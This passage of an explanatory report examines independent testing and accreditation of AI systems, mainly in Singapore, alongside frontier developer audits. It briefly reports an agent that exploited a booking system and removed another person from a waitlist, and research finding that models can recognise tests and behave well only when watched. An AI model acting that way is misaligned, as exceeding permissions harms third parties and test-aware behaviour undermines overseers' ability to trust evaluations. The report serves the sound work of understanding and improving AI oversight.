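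Resaro tested the search separately from the writing, which showed the operator's engineers that they should work on the search. The language model already stuck closely to its sources, so telling it to stick more closely to them would have achieved little.

### An assessment from outside the company

A group at Carnegie Mellon University has tried a different kind of outside assessment. In the framework described in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, the assessor interviews the people who commissioned, designed, built and use a system, and collects its data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for the team's process and its results.

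Unlike ASQI, the framework gives one overall grade. The lowest grade means the assessor didn't get enough access to judge. This is a sensible addition, since otherwise a company could avoid a bad grade by withholding evidence.

The researchers tried the framework on two real systems. The first was a tool for labelling business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four people. They learned that the firm's leaders had pushed for the tool because they wanted to show they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it was feasible. The team had not properly consulted the intended users and ended up, in one designer's words, "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never deployed the tool. The second system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. One of the seven people interviewed there, a user of the system, wanted to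 know how the model affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out.

A test of the labelling tool's accuracy would not have shown that nobody wanted it. ASQI starts with the intended use, so it might have led the tester to ask whether anyone wanted the tool, but only if someone had called in the tester before the firm built it.

The evidence for the framework is thin, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not collect the systems' data or performance results, so they tested the interviews much more than the technical assessment. The firm had already retired the labelling tool, which made its failure easier to see. Six experts gave mostly favourable views after a ten-minute presentation. One, a lawyer at a car company, could not imagine any employer volunteering for such an assessment, since internal teams usually know the business and the system better. The funders included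 PwC, an accounting firm that also worked as a tester in the Singapore pilot.

### Would an internal tester have found the same faults?

Outside testers have found real faults, including made-up material in the testimonials, a weak search in the legal assistant and a labelling tool that had no users. But insiders could use the same methods. Singapore Airlines had already tested its assistant's final answers and its separate parts before Resaro arrived. The Carnegie Mellon researchers say their framework suits qualified internal assessors equally well.

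The published cases probably also give too favourable a picture. Resaro wrote or led the accounts of all its tests except the main Tookitaki case study, which came from the AI Verify Foundation. The Foundation ran the pilot partly to help create a market for outside testing. A client whose system had failed badly would also have little reason to allow publication. This is separate from the problem of testers who depend on the tested party for their fees.

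To isolate the value of independence, a researcher would need an internal and an external team to test the same version of a system with the same access, time and budget, without seeing each other's results. The researcher would then compare both reports with the faults that appeared in use, and repeat this over many systems. No published study seems to have done this. The Gujarat experiment compared only outside auditors, under two sets of terms, and the Carnegie Mellon group leaves a comparison with organisations' existing practices to future work.

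The airline case comes closest, since an internal and an external test covered the same product. But the airline fixed the product's faults between the two tests, and Resaro built part of its test from the airline's questions. Resaro may also have asked many more questions. A fault that affects one question in a thousand has about a 39% chance of appearing in a test of 500 questions and a 94% chance in a test of 2,800. If the second test had found something new, its size could have been the reason.

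The Singapore pilot could not settle the question either, because its rules required every tester to come from outside the organisations that built or deployed the application. Its successor, the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), has matched companies with testers since July 2025. It could gather some of the missing evidence with little extra work by asking each company to submit its own test results before the outside tester starts.

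## What can independent testing not settle, and who checks the testers?

In the note to participants in the 2025 forum, Chin wrote that AI assurance seeks to "minimise the risk" of unintended and undesirable outcomes, a more modest aim than removing it. Chin also wanted the participants to understand why they diverged in their values, priorities and appetite for risk. Testing cannot remove such differences. If a laboratory finds that the bank's chatbot gets 2% of loan questions wrong, one director may want to launch it and another to wait. They would probably still disagree after the laboratory tested another five hundred questions.

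Chin's remark to ragTech that confidence ultimately comes from experienced people also implies a limit to automated grading. Suppose the chatbot gives 10 wrong answers in 500, and a model judge catches 8 of them but also marks 2% of the 490 right answers as wrong. The judge would then flag about 18 answers, more than half of which are right. A loan expert could clear up the false alarms by reading those 18 answers, but would have to search the other 482 to find the 2 mistakes the judge missed. So the quality of a test depends partly on who reads the answers and how many they read, and a buyer can't see that from the grades.

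### Tests go out of date

In their 2026 paper, Partnership on AI and Resaro call a test a snapshot that cannot guarantee how a system will behave in the long term. The vendor may replace the language model inside the chatbot, or the bank may change its loan terms. They therefore want assessment to continue after launch. But at a summit in Glasgow in March 2026, assurance firms reported that clients requested monitoring after launch less than any other service, according to Pratt's post on Partnership on AI's blog, *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*

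The bank could do some of this monitoring itself. If its staff checked 100 real answers a week, they would expect 2 mistakes at a 2% error rate and 10 at a 10% rate, so they would soon notice a serious decline in accuracy, but a rise from 2% to 3% could take months to detect. The staff would also see real customers' questions, which a laboratory can only imitate before launch.

Partnership on AI and Resaro warn that test methods from two years ago may be inadequate for today's systems. AI agents, which use tools and act on a user's behalf, are one example. In January 2026 Singapore released a starter kit for testing applications built on language models, such as chatbots, and in October it released another for agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent asked to book a gym class in Australia. The agent found a weakness in the booking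 system and removed someone else from the waitlist. It might have passed a test that checked only whether the user got a place. Testers who follow the new kit also examine which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions.

Frequent retesting adds to the cost. The FinMate test took about 150 hours of the two companies' time, so four such tests a year would take about 600 hours. Automated tests are cheaper to repeat, but only while the old tests still suit the system. Partnership on AI and Resaro warn that when small organisations skip tests they cannot afford, the resulting failures can also harm people outside those organisations.

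### Somebody must set the standard and act on the result

The bank must still decide which grades are good enough, and Partnership on AI and Resaro expect trade-offs, since no system will excel on every quality. It is better for the bank to set the minimum grades before it sees the results, because otherwise, if the chatbot gets a D for privacy, the project manager could lower the minimum from A to D and let it pass.

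The two organisations also concede that even the most rigorous evaluation has little practical value unless the organisation can act on it. The factories in Gujarat had a regulator that could cut off their power, but the bank's compliance officer may have no authority to postpone a launch the chief executive has already announced.

### What a tester gets to see

Clients give Resaro access to a system through an API, which lets Resaro's programs send questions and collect answers. With that access, Resaro can count wrong answers about loans, but it can't learn where the developer got its training data or whether managers overruled an engineer's warning. Resaro could diagnose the legal assistant's weak search only because it could examine the sources the assistant retrieved as well as its answers.

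Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, published in March 2026, reports that assurers often struggle to get the systems, components and documents they need. Pressure from buyers may persuade some companies to provide them, but Partnership on AI thinks governments may also have to intervene. Testers can sometimes work with less access. Chee reports that ST Engineering, a Singapore company, plans to open a centre in 2027 to check the software in robots, drones and robotaxis, and that it can look for weaknesses in finished software without the source code.

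Models could mislead independent testers even if the testers had better access. Smith (2026), in *Your AI Agent Knows It's Being Tested*, reports OpenAI research showing that models can spot tests and guess what the testers are checking. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass an independent laboratory's test as easily as its developer's.

### Singapore's programme for accrediting testers

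A buyer who wants an outside test must first judge the tester. EDB (2026), Singapore's economic development agency, explained that businesses have trouble finding capable testers because there is no clear definition of a qualified one. On 18 May 2026, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme to fill this gap. Teo said deployers naturally ask "who can I trust as a tester?", as quoted by Md Nur in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*. The AI Verify Foundation, which ran the earlier pilot, runs the programme.

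The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists the criteria for accrediting testing firms. The foundation assesses a firm's technical competence by comparing the specific tests it offers with guidelines such as the January starter kit. It also checks that the firm has a relevant track record, sound finances and enough capacity, is committed to doing business in Singapore, and can do what it advertises. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply again.

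On 14 October 2026 Singapore named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. In AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, warned that accreditation covers specific competencies and doesn't mean a firm can test every type of system. The agents kit came out the same day, so a buyer with an agent to test should ask whether the firm's accreditation covers agents.

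Chin seems to expect more of accreditation than the AI Verify Foundation does. The foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) quotes her as saying at a Singapore summit in May that accreditation brings independent evidence about how an AI product was built and "how it will perform in the real world". But the foundation accredits testers, not products. It warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a system is safe, and that an assessment does not cover later changes to the system, differences between deployments or risks from connecting it to other systems. Chin may have meant the tests that accredited firms carry out, which could provide some evidence about performance, though a test through an API would reveal little about how the product was built.

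### Resaro's ties to its accreditor

Resaro is a premier member of the AI Verify Foundation, which accredits it. By its own account, Resaro contributed testing algorithms to the foundation's toolkit and did early testing of Project Moonshot, the foundation's free software for evaluating language models. After the 2025 pilot, Resaro suggested the "formal accreditation of vendors and their test approaches" in a comment that the foundation published, and it later became one of the first firms to be accredited.

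In such a new field, the firms that know how to test are likely to be the ones that helped set up the institutions, so this overlap does not show favouritism. But a buyer has reason to ask who made the decision and on what evidence.

The programme requires firms to document their work and reapply every year, and the foundation earns no fee for approving them. However, the criteria it published before the launch contain no rule for applicants that are also members of the foundation, and no check that a tester is independent of its clients. Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, another testing firm, said at the May summit that accreditation would let firms prove that "there is independence". Accreditation on those criteria would not prove this, because a competent and solvent firm that let clients edit its findings could apparently meet them all. The foundation could reduce both problems by having people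 without ties to its members decide on applications, and by repeating a sample of each firm's tests, as the researchers in Gujarat did.

Resaro's plan to turn ASQI into an ETSI standard raises a similar issue. Once the standard exists, Resaro will no longer control the method alone, because rivals can use it and press for changes. But Resaro will have had the most practice with it, and any accreditor that adopted the standard would be examining Resaro on Resaro's own method. Singapore is also taking its work abroad. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed ISO/IEC standard for benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) that builds on IMDA's toolkits.

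### Should AI testing become a profession?

Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* (2026) recommends more than Singapore's published criteria require. It calls on overseeing bodies to reassess testers' skills regularly, keep public registers, hear from complainants and whistleblowers, and publish the results of disciplinary cases. It also suggests that testers' membership agreements could let the overseer see client information. This would be awkward for clients who already worry about confidentiality, but an overseer can hardly tell whether a report was too lenient without seeing the evidence behind it.

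*Going pro?* (2025), from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, considers whether to raise the quality of assurance by making it more like medicine or law, with training, certification, codes of conduct and membership bodies. The UK government, also in 2025, found weaknesses in the assurance market's quality, skills, innovation and access to information. It explored three models for assuring quality, and measures to address the other problems.

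A professional body can discipline the person who signs a misleading report, and the penalty still applies if that person changes employers. The bank can tell from a firm's accreditation that the firm had the right people and procedures at its last check, but those people may since have left. The government's attention to information access usefully adds to either approach, because even a well-trained tester can't report on documents the developer withholds.

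Buyers also need to know what each accreditation covers. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* describes a scheme from CREST, a cybersecurity non-profit, for firms that test the security of generative AI. BSI (2025), a British certification body, announced that the national accreditor had approved it to certify companies' AI management systems. The bank could therefore meet three "accredited" firms: one that tests whether its chatbot answers correctly, one that tries to break into the chatbot, and one that checks how the bank manages AI in general.

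### Why few organisations ask for outside tests

Pratt reports that demand for independent assurance is low because regulators have not made clear what they expect, and because organisations don't know what assurance offers, fear exposing proprietary systems, and know little about the risks of new ones. At the Glasgow workshop, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. When asked what would help most, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, through public registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. The respondents were attending a workshop on assurance, so the poll is a poor guide to what buyers think.

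Imperial College London found that organisations in British defence and security seek third-party assurance partly because they lack skilled staff of their own. Confusion about what assurers offer, barriers to sharing information, a lack of funding and slow procurement limit demand. Of these, testing firms could largely fix only the confusion by explaining their services better.

Low demand casts some doubt on Chin's claim that testing speeds up adoption. If a test reliably got hesitant boards to approve products sooner, more companies would presumably pay for one. They may not know about the benefit, as Pratt's second reason suggests. But Partnership on AI attributes demand to regulation, liability and market expectations, and the first two depend largely on lawmakers and courts.

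Insurance could also help if insurers charged less for tested systems. Partnership on AI doubts that this will happen soon, because the insurance industry needs assurance to develop further first. Insurance would mainly cover legal liability, which leaves out harms for which nobody can sue.

### Auditing the developer instead of the product

Governments have begun to create demand, but mostly for audits of AI developers rather than tests of AI systems. Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards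 for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later. The companies also choose their own auditors, which is the weakness that Duflo and colleagues studied.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI and a prominent advocate of auditing whole developers, argues that audits should look beyond individual systems to a company's information security, safety decisions and internal use of AI models. A test of a finished product can miss all three. For example, a developer might use a powerful model internally for months before any customer sees it, or store it so carelessly that someone could steal it.

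Brundage also wants a scale of assurance levels that would show what an audit can and cannot establish. The first level would be the baseline for developers of the most advanced AI, and the second would be a near-term goal for the leading few of them. Brundage sees many of the same obstacles that application testers face, including too few auditors, weak incentives to hire them and the need for someone to oversee them.

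The two kinds of examination find different faults. An audit of the language model's developer would not reveal that the bank's chatbot quotes last year's interest rate, and Resaro's test of the chatbot would not reveal that the developer has poor security. Partnership on AI has called assurance most critical for the finished system, while Pratt, on its blog, calls external assurance "perhaps most critical" for frontier models, because their worst failures could be irreversible. Both can be right, because a bank's customers are much more likely to be harmed by a wrong interest rate than by a stolen model, but a stolen model could do far more damage.

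The new audits may therefore do little for Chin's business or for the bank. Illinois will require them of a few very large developers, but the far more numerous organisations that deploy chatbots and search assistants mostly remain free to skip outside testing. If the developers' auditors hire from the same small pool of skilled testers, the bank may even have to pay more for its own test.
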